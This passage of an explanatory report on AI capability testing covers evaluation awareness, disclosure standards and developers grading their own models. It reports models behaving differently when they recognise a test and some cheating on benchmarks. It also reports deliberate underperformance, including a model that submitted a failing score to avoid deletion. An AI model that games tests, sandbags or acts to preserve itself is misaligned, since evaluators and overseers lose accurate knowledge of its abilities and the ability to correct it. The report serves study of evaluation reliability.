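OpenAI's results suggested that o3 was no better than its predecessor, while SecureBio's showed a gain of nine points. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. A developer that judges a new model by comparing it with an older one could draw the wrong conclusion from a saturated test. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the comparison is an imperfect check on repeatability.

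Even one organisation's results may not be comparable over time, as with CAISI's two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2. AISI has also tightened its controls on internet access, which it had provided to mirror an attacker's tools, so a model tested under the new rules may score lower than an equally capable one tested before.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can change how the model behaves.

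Researchers have found signs of evaluation awareness in models' internal activity as well as in what they write. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. The classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones, which suggests that the model represents the difference but doesn't show that the difference affects its behavior.

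Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions, so counting only disclosures would have wrongly suggested that awareness was falling.

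UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest figure, with a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considering that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The evaluation tested the model's behaviour, not its CBRN or cyber capability. Considering the possibility is also weaker than concluding that it is true. If the model considered the same possibility in 90% of real conversations, the 96% figure would be weak evidence that it can tell tests from real use.

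Anthropic tried to count how often Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affected what it did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that a judge linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of the company's automated audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The figure would be 43% whether awareness made the model more careful or less careful in those audits.

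### What awareness does to behaviour

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look safe would be expected to do better there.

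The gap may exist because models misunderstood what the tests were for. It was largest for models that most often stated the wrong objective. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. Recording what models think a test is for may therefore be more useful than counting how often they notice one.

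A small experiment by peralice seems to conflict with this, but may not. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line also hinted at the benchmark's purpose, so it may have worked for the reason Hsu and Arnesen suggest. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

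Hobbhahn describes tests in which removing a model's awareness of being tested led to more covert harmful behaviour, and adding it led to less. Awareness made the models in those tests look safer than they were, whereas the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study looked less safe. Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every result.

### Deliberate underperformance

All these experiments measured behaviour such as cheating or ignoring a restriction. No published study appears to have measured how much evaluation awareness changes scores on CBRN or cyber capability tests. It could lower scores if a model hides an ability that would lead to restrictions, or raise them if the model tries harder because it expects its work to be graded.

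GPT-6 Astra underperformed on purpose in OpenAI's testing, and models have done the same in other tests. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers internally but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. These cases show that a low score can understate what a model can do, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary capability tests.

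Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists for this argument include the possibility that those capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

Detection may also become harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) track the properties that allow monitors to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Many are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, because its written reasoning may not reveal that it has recognised a test. With that access, evaluators could alter the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes, as testers did in alignment tests of Mythos Preview.

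### What developers disclose

Readers can judge these errors only if developers explain how they ran their tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for automated tests of chemical and biological ability, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation methods, number of runs, uncertainty and agreement between graders. The standard measures how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test can still score highly if the developer describes it fully.

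Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the published reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria rather than the full 28, probably because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Sixteen of the 23 were each met at least partly by one or more developers, and eight of those were met fully. No developer met the other seven.

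No single report came close to that combined result. For its best-reported test, Anthropic met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and Google met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Much of the missing information would have been easy to add, since another developer had already published the equivalent. For the virology test, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error.

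Leaving out human scores can hide an important result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and possibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

None of the developers gave example questions, fully described their elicitation methods, or said which results would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the model needed only to recall simple facts or had to plan and reason, so they would have learned little even from an exact score.

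All three researchers who made the comparison had helped to write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might judge some criteria differently. They asked the companies to point out mistakes. They examined only three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed, and did not assess uplift trials or expert red teaming. Their results are therefore a poor guide to reporting in late 2026 or to how well companies report trials with people.

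### Reasons for withholding details

It is sensible to omit some details of a dangerous-capability test, because malicious people could learn from a full account what to ask a model or which of its abilities to exploit. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test for later models. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out sensitive details, show them to an independent third party, and publish that party's statement about what it saw. In many cases a company could also publish one example question with the most sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in its 2024 planning study.

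Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since the methods that bring out a model's full ability may be valuable to competitors. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR's report did not note every redaction, but METR thought the ones it left out removed nothing important to its conclusions. Unless someone independent has seen the missing material, readers can't tell whether a company withheld it to protect the public, its business or its reputation.

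### Companies that grade themselves

A developer usually chooses the tests, decides how to run them, interprets the results and profits from the release. It can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything. If it runs five equally defensible versions of a test, each with a random error of about three points, and publishes only the lowest score, that score will on average be about 3.5 points below the model's true ability. This is one reason for developers to state in advance which result will count.

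McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of the heart risks of its drug Vioxx as examples of misleading safety claims, though they don't accuse AI companies of anything similar. These cases are a reason for customers and governments not to rely only on a manufacturer's word, especially when companies test their models on tight commercial schedules. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. That should reduce the pressure on testers, though both groups still work for the same company.

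Outside reviewers can help, although developers often control what they see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had access only to the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits after its feedback but did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future work. Their review covered misalignment and did not independently check Anthropic's biological or cyber ratings.

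METR had much better access for its investigation at OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days at the company and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission shows that refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent.

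Developers can also decide not to use a particular outside tester. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported in September that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to the institute. Jones described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute, which later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute said it wanted to work with companies on better practices rather than impose requirements. It therefore still depends on developers' cooperation to test their models before release.
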